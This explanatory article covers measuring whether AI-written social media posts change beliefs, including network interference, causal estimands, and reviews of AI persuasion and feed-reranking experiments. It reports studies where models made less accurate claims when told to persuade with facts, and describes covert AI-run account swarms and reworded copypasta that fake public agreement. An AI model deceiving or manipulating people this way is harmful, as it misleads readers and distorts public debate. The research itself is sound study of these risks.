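# Measuring whether AI-written posts change beliefs on social platforms: exposure mappings and causal inference under network interference

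## Why can an ordinary experiment miss the effect of AI-written posts?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a vast amount of text, that writes fluent prose on request. People use these models to write social media posts, whether a single post for one person or all the posts for a campaign that runs hundreds of accounts. An AI-written post is a post whose text came wholly or mostly from a model. If a person wrote the text and a model only revised it, the post is AI-edited, which raises different questions.

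Whether AI-written posts change people's beliefs is a causal question, and the standard way to answer causal questions is a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly choose some people to see the posts, withhold the posts from everyone else, and compare the two groups afterwards. This works well for most pills, because one patient's pill doesn't affect other patients. But users of a social platform pass things on to one another, so somebody who never received a post may well hear about it from somebody who did.

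Most existing studies avoid this problem because each participant reads alone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of AI influence generally ask people how far they agree with a statement before and after they read a text or chat with a model. These studies can show whether a message persuades its reader, but not what happens when readers and their friends can influence one another.

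### The logic of a randomised experiment

Suppose a city is debating a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre. On a local platform with 1,000 readers, some accounts begin to publish AI-written posts in favour of the charge. With the platform's help, researchers draw lots: 500 readers will find the posts in their feeds, and for the other 500 the platform will hide them. Two weeks later every reader reports, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that the city should introduce the charge. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

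Statisticians define two potential outcomes for a reader, Maya. Y(1) is the number she would report if her feed contained the posts, and Y(0) is the number she would report if it did not. The effect of the posts on Maya is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect because she lives through only one of the two situations. For this reason, Bhadra and Schweinberger (2025) describe causal inference as a missing data problem in their review of the field, *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*.

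Researchers therefore settle for the average treatment effect, the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all readers. Randomisation lets them estimate it. The lottery assigns readers regardless of age, politics or car, so the two groups should be alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure. Researchers can then use the mean belief of the readers without the posts to estimate what the other readers would have believed, on average, without them.

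All of this assumes that Maya's belief would be the same whatever the other 999 readers saw, which is why the brackets in Y(1) contain only her own treatment. This no-interference assumption is one part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). The other part is, roughly, that the treatment comes in one version. Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome.

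If other readers' assignments can affect Maya, she no longer has just two potential outcomes. She has one for every possible assignment of all the readers. With N readers, each either shown the posts or not, there are 2 to the power N possible assignments, or 1,024 for ten readers. Felton (2026) points out in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that the average treatment effect also stops being well defined. Comparing Maya with the posts to Maya without them is incomplete unless we specify what everyone else sees.

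### How a real effect disappears from the data

Suppose every reader starts with a belief score of 50 and the AI-written posts contain one good argument. Anyone who encounters the argument moves to 60, whether they read it in the feed or hear it from a friend. Encountering it again doesn't change their score any further.

The 500 readers with the posts in their feeds all end at 60. Suppose 400 of the other 500 hear the argument from a contact and also move to 60, while the remaining 100 stay at 50. The mean in this second group is then 58, so the researchers report an effect of 2 points, even though 900 of the 1,000 readers have moved by 10. If the last 100 had heard the argument and moved to 60 too, both groups would have averaged 60, and the experiment would have found no effect even though every reader had changed their mind.

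Suppose instead that repetition matters, so that a reader gains 4 points from posts in their own feed and up to 6 more from contacts, in proportion to the share of those contacts whose feeds contain the posts. With half the readers treated, the groups average 57 and 53. The 4-point difference equals the effect of a reader's own feed, but beliefs would rise by 10 points if everybody saw the posts.

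The size of the experiment also matters, in a different way for each story. The table gives the difference researchers would measure under three designs. The hiding design assumes that the argument reaches everyone when all other readers see the posts.

| Design | One hearing is enough | Every source adds |
|---|---|---|
| Show the posts to a few scattered readers and to nobody else | 10 | 4 |
| Show the posts to half of all readers | 2 | 4 |
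| Hide the posts from a few scattered readers while all others see them | 0 | 4 |
| Actual gap between everybody seeing them and nobody seeing them | 10 | 10 |

If hearing a claim once is enough to change a reader's belief, a small experiment on new posts measures the effect correctly, but a large one does not. If each additional source adds to the effect, no design that compares individual readers comes close to measuring it, however carefully it is run. Researchers would not know beforehand which case applies.

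The table also shows why one word, "effect", is too few. Write Y(own; others) for a reader's belief given what is in their own feed and what is in everyone else's. The direct effect is the effect of one's own treatment while the treatment of others stays fixed. The spillover effect is the effect of other people's treatment while one's own stays fixed. The total effect is the difference between treating everybody and treating nobody, and it splits into the other two:

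Y(1; all) − Y(0; none) = [Y(1; all) − Y(0; all)] + [Y(0; all) − Y(0; none)]

The first bracket on the right is a direct effect and the second is a spillover effect. If every source adds to the effect, the direct effect is 4 and the spillover effect is 6. If one hearing is enough, they are 0 and 10, although the direct effect would be 10 if nobody else had the posts. A direct effect therefore depends on what other people were getting at the time, so that has to be reported with it. Bhadra and Schweinberger say that there are no universal definitions of causal effects under interference, and some of the definitions they review average over every assignment the lottery could have produced.

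Felton's central distinction is between a local intervention, which changes things for one person, and a global one, which changes them for everybody. He writes about whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, but the distinction applies directly to AI-written posts. He illustrates it with a badly ventilated apartment building full of heavy smokers. Persuading one tenant to quit improves her lungs a little, but persuading all of them helps her far more.

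Felton also points out that recruiting people who do not know one another removes interference between participants but not the influence of friends outside the study. A thousand strangers scattered across a large platform may satisfy the no-interference assumption within the sample while each of them is surrounded by people who are reading and discussing the posts. The experiment is then valid for the local effect but does not measure the global one.

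Platform engineers treat this as a sizeable practical problem. *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects* (2026) cites evidence that the bias from interference can be about as large as the treatment effect. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), which covers experiments on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, describes the usual case, in which treated users influence control users by sharing and the estimate comes out too low. The bias can also go the other way. If enthusiastic friends had annoyed the hidden group into opposing the charge, lowering that group's support to 47, the measured difference would have been 13, larger than the effect on anyone who read the posts. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) usually expect bias towards zero but allow that overestimates occur.

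### The routes from one reader to another

Resharing is the most obvious route. The platform can hide the original posts from Maya, but her friend Tom may reshare one, post a screenshot, or put the argument in his own words. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar real case. Experimenters switched some Facebook users to a chronological feed to remove the influence of the ranking algorithm, but those users' friends still had the algorithm and kept resharing what it showed them.

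Replies and conversations work differently because they can spread a belief without repeating any of the post. Tom reads the posts, comes to support the charge, and argues for it in comments on an unrelated post. Bhadra and Schweinberger reserve the word contagion for cases like this, where a change in one person's outcome changes another's, and use spillover only where the treatment itself reaches another person. The two are hard to tell apart in data. If researchers measure beliefs only once and find that Maya and Tom agree, Tom may have influenced Maya, Maya may have influenced Tom, or something unmeasured may have influenced both. The term spillover effect, as defined above, covers both contagion and spillover in this narrower sense.

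The ranking system, the software that selects and orders the posts in a feed, connects readers who don't know each other. When treated readers click on posts about the charge, the system may start ranking similar posts higher for everybody. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on video recommendations, describes two ways this can happen. Signals from treated users can enter model components that all users share, and popular videos can accumulate higher scores, which raises their rank for the control group too. Both would shrink the measured difference between the groups. The platform in that study updated its models in batches, which delays these effects, so a short experiment may avoid some of them.

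AI-written posts can also change what other people write. If posts about the charge attract attention, human users and newspapers have a reason to write more about it, and opponents have a reason to answer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues stress that platforms shape what people see partly through the incentives they give creators. Felton makes a similar point about institutions, such as news outlets that alter their coverage to suit what spreads. This effect is especially hard for an experiment to detect because it can reach both groups equally and so cancel out of the comparison.

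Readers may also change whom they follow. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment with a language-model bot in small human networks. Most participants followed the bot for at least one round. Even excluding the bot, the people they chose to follow had more accurate beliefs than the people the control group followed. An account can therefore change what someone later reads from other people.

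People also talk offline, where no platform records the conversation. The best evidence that this matters comes from voting. In 2010 Facebook showed a get-out-the-vote message to tens of millions of American users, and researchers checked turnout against public records. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the message brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends, and that a repeat in 2012 produced about 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 indirect ones. These were close friends, about five per user, and most probably knew the user in person.

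The design of the 2012 study resembles the hiding design in the table. Facebook assigned 96% of users to receive both a banner and stories about friends who had voted, and only 1% to receive neither. Nearly everyone in the control group therefore had friends who had seen the message. Comparing the two groups directly gave a turnout gain of 0.17 percentage points, too noisy to distinguish from chance. After the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate was 0.24 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.44). Both estimates leave out almost all of the effect that friends had on one another. Jones and colleagues found that effect only by relating each person's turnout to the number of close friends who had received the banner. Each such friend added about 0.10 points. The stories in the feed had no detectable effect on friends, so spillover should be measured case by case.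 Turnout is also a behaviour, and beliefs about a congestion charge may not spread as well as a reminder that it is election day.

### Four different questions about AI-written posts

The question "Do AI-written posts change beliefs?" can mean at least four things. Each corresponds to a different estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate, and a good estimate of one can be a poor estimate of another.

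The narrowest is the authorship effect: a reader sees a message from a model instead of a comparable message from a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, made a comparison of this sort in live conversations and found that AI systems moved people's policy views further than champion debaters did. That advantage vanished when the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, so the result depends on what counts as comparable. The authorship effect is also distinct from the effect of labeling who wrote a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), nearly 95% of the participants who saw such a label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far the message moved them.

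An authorship effect of zero would mean that AI-written and human-written posts are equally persuasive. AI-written posts could still change beliefs, because human-written posts can. If the accounts in the running case could not have afforded human writers, the relevant comparison is between an AI-written post and no post.

That comparison, between one reader seeing an extra AI-written post and not seeing it, is the added-post effect. "Not seeing it" needs careful definition because something else will fill the slot in the feed, perhaps an unrelated post or an argument against the charge. Like the authorship effect, this is a direct effect on a single reader while everyone else's feed stays the same, so it needs no network estimand. An experiment on a live platform can still misestimate it if the control group hears the argument anyway, as the 2 in the table shows.

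The feed-share effect is the effect of raising the AI-written share of a whole feed, say from 5% to 30%. Multiplying the added-post effect by the number of extra posts estimates this effect poorly, because the tenth post may repeat the first, or several posts together may make a view look popular in a way that no single post could. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the social consequences of AI persuasion also depend on how it compares with what it displaces, and that exposure to content generally varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. If only Maya's feed changes, the feed-share effect is still a direct effect with a larger dose, but if every feed changes, her friends change too and the effect also involves the network.

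The broadest effect is the campaign effect, the difference between a world with the whole operation and one without it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an operation could involve: many AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate, add likes to posts to make a view seem widely held, and adjust their output to whatever draws engagement. People may then reshare that output. If feeds fill with AI-written posts, ranking systems and users may both rely more on famous or verified accounts. The paper is mostly a forecast and presents these harms as conditional, but it identifies processes that a comparison between two groups of readers leaves out.

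Measuring the campaign effect always requires a network estimand, and the total effect is the natural starting point, but it can miss part of what the campaign does. Hiding the AI-written posts from all 1,000 readers would remove the text but leave the accounts' likes in place, along with any effect those likes had on the ranking of human posts. The total effect also compares reaching everyone with reaching no one, which can be too extreme because a real campaign reaches only some people. Bhadra and Schweinberger make this point about advertisers, who may care more about reaching part of an audience than about either extreme.

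Estimating any of these network quantities requires reducing the 2^N potential outcomes. Aronow and Samii (2013) observe in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* that if each reader could respond differently to every possible assignment, there would be no meaningful way to estimate average effects of exposure. They use an exposure mapping, a function that reduces everyone's treatments to the few features assumed to matter for one person, such as how many of the accounts she follows published an AI-written post.

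Time complicates all four. Hiding posts from people who have read them for a year differs from never having shown them. Someone who has already accepted an argument may keep the belief when the posts stop, so a two-week experiment that hides the posts may find little effect even if they had a large one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to judging a language-learning app by asking long-time users to stop for a week.

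### Belief, expressed stance and engagement

The readers in the running example answer a survey. Surveys cost money and people drop out of them, so researchers may want to infer beliefs from posts and clicks instead, which the platform already stores.

In *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021) tested how well people's tweets match their survey answers. They compared the two for 1,129 Americans on Donald Trump, lockdowns, masks and COVID-19 vaccines, using annotators to judge each user's stance from the tweets. The annotators almost never identified users who had given neutral survey answers as neutral. Among users whose survey answers were not neutral, about 30% of those judged pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey.

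Timing explains some of that gap, since many people who doubted a vaccine in 2020 later tweeted happily about getting one. But the same person's answers to two surveys matched more often than a survey answer matched a tweet, whatever the interval between them. Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds. If so, a campaign that moved wavering readers from 45 to 55 on the congestion charge could change what they post very little.

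*Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* states its conclusion in its title. To the extent that this is right, a shared article reveals something about the sharer's followers as well as the sharer. Counting stances in posts is also misleading when AI models write some of the posts. If two hundred AI-run accounts praise the charge, measured support on the platform will rise even if no human reader changes their mind.

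Engagement, meaning clicks, likes, reshares and time spent, is an even less direct measure of belief, because people click on things that infuriate them. During the 2020 US election, researchers removed all reshared content from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Clicks and reactions fell, and so did users' knowledge of the news, according to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a summary from IDDP at George Washington University. The study's full title says that reshares "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

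A change in belief also doesn't determine what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) compared 15 versions of a conversation in which AI models urged people to sign real petitions. The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Researchers studying AI-written posts therefore have to choose the outcome they measure as carefully as the comparison they make. To find out whether the posts change beliefs, they have to ask readers what they believe, which takes effort and money.

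## How much do AI-written messages persuade people who are studied one at a time?

In most experiments that ask people what they believe, researchers recruit hundreds or thousands of participants from a paid online panel. Some read a text or chat with a model, while a control group reads something unrelated or nothing. The participants don't interact with each other, so the no-interference assumption holds about as well as it ever does. These experiments can estimate the added-post effect or the authorship effect, but only for people taking a survey rather than scrolling through a feed.

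### How far one message moves a reader

The most useful estimate for a single text comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a project mainly about conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults to find out what makes language models persuasive on political issues. In two of their three experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the message in one experiment, and GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote it in the other. The conversations moved people further than the messages did, by 2.94 points on a 100-point scale for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. Those gaps were 41% and 52% of the message's own effect, so the message alone must have moved readers by about 7 points in both experiments.

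Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found smaller shifts, of 2.5 to 4 points, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. Neither conversation nor tailoring the message to the reader clearly beat a single generic message. That is weak evidence that the formats are equal, because a small sample can easily miss a difference of 3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the studies that had found no gap were smaller than theirs.

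The topic probably matters too. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential, 2025 Canadian federal or 2025 Polish presidential election. A conversation of about six minutes moved the American participants by nearly 4 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. That is more than a typical video advert moves people, but much less than the shift of about 10 points after conversations about British policy questions. Most American voters had presumably made up their minds about the candidates long before.

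*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* reports a larger effect. In that study, 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and support rose by 9.74 points on average. Every participant read a message, so there was no control group to show how much support would have risen anyway, for example because people guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The researchers also deliberately picked policies on which few people hold firm views. The 7 points from the British experiments are a better guide, but they were measured with a text several times longer than most posts.

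### Models against human writers

All these figures compare an AI-written message with no message, or with the same reader's views beforehand. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) instead asked whether models persuade better than people. They searched for experiments up to May 2025 and applied strict criteria, which left seven studies with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates.

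The meta-analysis combined the estimates using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of the answers, with a correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02 in favour of the models (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093). If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, this is half a point, with an interval from about 1 point in favour of human writers to a little over 2 points in favour of models.

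The estimates varied, and about 76% of the variation reflected real differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so the average may describe few of them well. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the topic, or the format (a single message or a conversation) explained the variation. None did alone, but together they accounted for 82% of it. However, that analysis fitted six coefficients to 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 persuade better than GPT-4 when topic and format are the same, which is hard to believe.

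The most relevant estimates for social media posts are the seven in which people read a single message, all of which tested older models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). Two of the seven measured only how persuasive readers thought a vaccination message was, not whether it changed their beliefs. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) measured policy support and found messages from models and from people about equally effective. The largest of these studies, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein and colleagues, 2024), had 4,116 American participants. It showed that text from GPT-3 davinci, a model from 2020, could raise agreement with propaganda claims, but it provides little evidence about current models.

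A more recent experiment used posts that looked like posts. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed each participant six appeals from cancer charities, laid out as on X and limited to 280 characters. GPT-4.5 had written three of them and people had written the other three, and participants did not know which were which. Each participant could divide a bonus of ten cents between themselves and the charities. The AI-written appeals did slightly better in both experiments:

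| Human writers | Participants | Share of bonus per AI-written post | Share of bonus per human-written post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 students and researchers in behavioural science | 658 | 14.2% | 12.7% |
| 164 members of the public, with $10 prizes for the best appeals | 642 | 13.3% | 10.5% |

The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they amount to only 0.15 and 0.28 of a cent per post. Donations to all six posts came from the same ten cents, so what one post received depended on the other five. The experiments therefore show which appeals people preferred when both kinds were side by side, but not whether a feed of AI-written appeals would raise more money in total than a feed of human-written ones.

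In conversation, AI systems are clearly more persuasive than people. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ordinary members of the public moved people's views by 4.7 points relative to a control group that chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

### Why "AI-written" is not one treatment

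Who wrote a message can affect how persuasive it is only through the words, how fast they arrive, or what the reader believes about the author. Participants in most of these experiments don't know who wrote what, so a gap in persuasion between models and people has to come from the words or their speed.

In the debate experiments, the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Limiting the models to human length and speed removed their persuasive advantage and cut the number of checkable factual claims they made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very closely. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference in persuasion between models and people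 was indistinguishable from zero.

This doesn't prove that the claims made the messages persuasive, because the limit shortened everything else in them too. The 2025 experiments provide some randomised support. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned models to different persuasion strategies, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The facts did not have to be true, since 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate under the instruction to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

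If models' advantage comes from making more claims, a short post leaves little room for it. The charity appeals by GPT-4.5 averaged 36 words. A campaign could spread its claims over many posts, but its effect would no longer be that of a single message.

AI-written messages also differ from human ones in tone. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Nearly all the models' replies expressed some trust in the other person, which was rare in the human comments that had changed someone's mind. Paid raters thought the AI replies were more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of comparisons. However, the raters were guessing how someone else would react, and the study didn't measure whether the AI replies changed anyone's mind. Caffier and colleagues found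 that GPT-4.5 used longer words and more positive and moral language than either group of human writers. Any of these differences might explain the extra donations.

A further difference is that a model can rewrite a message for every reader at almost no cost. So far the benefit of this personalisation looks small. In the British experiments it added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. In the donation experiments, appeals tailored to a reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity beat generic ones only in the experiment whose human writers were members of the public writing for people like themselves, although GPT-4.5's appeals were the same in both experiments. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person raised less than correctly tailored ones.

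Some comparisons of AI and human persuasion change the medium as well as the author. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with 12,988 participants that compared a chatbot's text with a human-made video of 30 to 60 seconds. A difference between the two could come from the format as easily as from the author.

An experimenter studying AI-written posts should say which features of the posts are part of the treatment. An experiment on what happens when a campaign replaces its writers with a model should keep the model's usual length and tone, because the campaign would get them too. To test whether models argue better than people, the experimenter has to match the AI-written and human-written posts on length and number of claims.

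### When readers know an AI wrote it

The label study isolates the other route, the reader's belief about the author. Participants all read the same text on a given policy, but some were told that an "expert AI model" had written it, some that a "policy expert" had, and some were told nothing about the author. Support shifted 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (95% interval for the difference −2.89 to 0.80), and 0.11 points more than with no label (−1.73 to 1.96). These results are consistent with a modest penalty for AI authorship, but not with one large enough to cancel a shift of 7 points. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by about 3 points.

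Evidence from health communication suggests that labels can make a difference. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss. The Debrief reports a study in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. Credibility is not the same as belief, but both results suggest that a label's effect depends on the message. The label study used calm, factual texts whose errors the researchers had corrected by hand, and it paired "AI" with "expert", which may have reduced any penalty from the label.

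### Many versions of one claim

People who run influence campaigns often have many accounts publish the same message word for word, a tactic known as copypasta. A language model can reword the message each time, so that the posts look like independent opinions. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, call the result AIPasta. They took real copypasta from two American disinformation campaigns of 2020, one claiming the election was stolen and one about the pandemic, and used GPT-3.5-turbo to paraphrase it.

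The experiment's 1,200 participants read sets of ten posts. In the two treatment groups, seven of the ten posts repeated the campaign's claim, in either identical or reworded form. The experiment is one of the few that come close to measuring the feed-share effect, because it varies the make-up of a small feed. Participants rated belief on a six-point scale, and the table gives the estimated differences with 95% intervals.

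| Outcome | Reworded copies against control | Identical copies against control | Reworded against identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | 0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
| Perceived public agreement with the campaign's broad claim | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | 0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
| Willingness to share | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

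Reworded copies made people think that more of the public agreed with the claim, while identical copies did not detectably do so. But the direct comparison in the last column shows no reliable difference between the two on any outcome, so these results don't establish that rewording works better. Neither kind of repetition reliably changed belief across the whole sample. Among people who read reworded copies, belief in the exact claim rose more for Republicans than for Democrats, but Dash and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance.

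The test was hard because the claims were famous, almost four years had passed, and average belief in them was low, between 2.5 and 2.9 on the six-point scale. The results might differ for a new claim on which people had no opinion. The effect on perceived agreement is also relevant to platforms, where people's ideas of what others think can influence what they say to one another.

### How long the change lasts

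Most of these experiments measure belief within minutes. Where researchers went back later, much of the change had gone:

- One month after the British conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.
- About a third of the effect on voters remained after more than a month, according to a summary of Lin and colleagues' experiments.
- In the contest with debaters, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero.

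The remaining 1.9 points are small but informative because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, people who had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have little reason to keep doing so for months. But all three follow-ups measured the effects of conversations, so they don't show how quickly the effect of a 200-word message fades, let alone that of a post. A feed can also repeat an argument every day, and we don't yet know whether repetition sustains the effect.

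### Which models the experiments used

All of these single-message experiments used models that their makers have since superseded. The newest was GPT-4.5, from early 2025, which wrote the charity appeals, and the 200-word messages in one of the two British experiments that used such messages. Researchers have tested newer models in conversation. The contest with debaters and professional canvassers ran until May 2026 and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, which are also no longer the strongest models available.

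Newer models may well write more persuasive posts, but the size of the improvement is hard to predict from the conversations. In the 2025 experiments, a tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasion, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that larger models may increase persuasion more in conversations than in single messages.

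### From a survey to a feed

Suppose a survey experiment finds that a 200-word argument for the congestion charge shifts readers' views by 7 points. What would happen if the same text appeared in Maya's feed?

Social media users might not read the post. Survey participants are paid to read, and researchers commonly discard those who don't. The label study, for example, recruited 1,725 people and dropped the 124 who failed an attention check. If one user in ten reads a post and the rest scroll past unaffected, a 7-point effect on readers becomes an average effect of 0.7 points. Detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes about a hundred times as many participants. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long political conversation with a model outside a survey, and the same doubt applies to long posts.

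A platform user who does read an AI-written message will probably read other things too. A typical survey experiment presents one side of an argument and asks for an opinion straight afterwards. On a platform, if the message supports a new charge, the next post may be from a shopkeeper explaining why the charge would ruin her. The survey result still shows that the argument can persuade someone who pays attention to it, but not how persuasive it is when that person also sees a reply.

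Maya will also see who published the post, which can matter a good deal. The label study removed names, institutions and any other sign of where a message came from. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was biased. By the same logic, an AI-run account that poses as a neighbour could gain trust. It may also matter whether people know that an AI is trying to persuade them. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew this (Nature Asia, 2025), but a covert campaign would not disclose it.

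Finally, Maya can talk to Tom. With rare exceptions, such as the small-network experiment with a personalised bot, studies of AI persuasion keep participants apart, so they estimate the effect of showing a post to a few scattered readers and nobody else. In the congestion-charge example, that design captured the total effect if hearing the message once was enough, but less than half of it if every source added to the effect. A survey result of 7 points could likewise be nearly the whole effect of a campaign that reaches everyone, or only the part that doesn't depend on other people.

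## What have experiments inside live social media feeds measured?

To measure a message's effect in a feed, where people skip posts and read replies, researchers have to change real feeds. Platforms can do this easily but have rarely let outsiders take part. Independent researchers have therefore used browser extensions, small programs that participants install and that can alter a web page before it appears.

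### How an extension changes a feed

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) is a practical guide to the method, with X as its example. Suppose Maya has agreed to take part and installed the extension.

1. She opens X, and her browser requests posts from the company's servers, which return a batch of about 35.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and can forward it to the researchers' own server.
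3. Software there scores every post. It may only look for keywords, or it may use a language model to judge whether, say, a post insults supporters of a party.
4. The software changes the batch according to Maya's treatment group. It can move posts up or down, remove them, insert others, or edit a post's text or its number of likes.
5. The page displays the altered batch, and the extension logs which posts appeared on Maya's screen and what she did with them.
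6. As she scrolls, X sends further batches and the process repeats.

The control group installs the extension too. It should process their feeds in the same way but discard the changes, so that both groups wait equally long. In an experiment on X, the wait was about three seconds when the feed first loaded, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned it afterwards.

The method works in a desktop browser but not in a phone app. It also gives researchers only the posts that the platform has already selected, so they can easily move a kind of post down the feed but may struggle to find more of it to move up. They can add posts from chosen accounts or other participants' feeds, or generate new ones. Piccardi and colleagues advise researchers who remove a post to record what replaced it, because the replacement may also matter.

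### Three experiments on ranking

Two of the three main experiments were designed mostly to change affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people who support the other party. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Hostility is a feeling about people, and it may respond differently from a belief about a policy such as a congestion charge.

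*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X in the summer before the 2024 American presidential election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers targeted posts that expressed at least four of them. They left all feeds alone for three days, then changed the treated participants' feeds for the next seven.

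For some participants, the extension pushed the hostile posts far down the feed. This cut their exposure by 91% compared with a control group, and they ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, the extension inserted about 11 hostile posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds. Exposure rose by 23%, and participants became 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

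A 23% increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91% cut. If every hostile post had the same effect, the cut's effect should have been about four times as large. Both intervals are wide, so the similarity could be due to chance. But the inserted posts also differed from the removed ones, because the researchers chose posts that matched the participant's politics. A count of posts may therefore be a poor measure of a reader's exposure.

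The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report on 9,386 people whose Facebook, Reddit and X feeds an extension controlled for up to six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers chose three of the five ranking algorithms through a competition and added two of their own:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
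- Another did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that defied stereotypes about the two parties.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets.

The extension logged 196 million items that participants saw. Together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between participants' feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Polarisation was one of ten outcomes the researchers had planned to test, and only three showed a statistically significant effect, so this result alone is not strong evidence. It is more believable because all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction. The effect was individually significant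 for two of them, the one that also moved insults down (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044).

The experiment on X measured a 2.1-degree change in warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues compare this with their 1.5 degrees, but theirs is a change in the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other. That gap shrank partly because participants felt cooler towards their own side.

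*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared two feeds that X itself ranked. In 2023 users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one that showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants also ran an extension that recorded their feeds without changing them.

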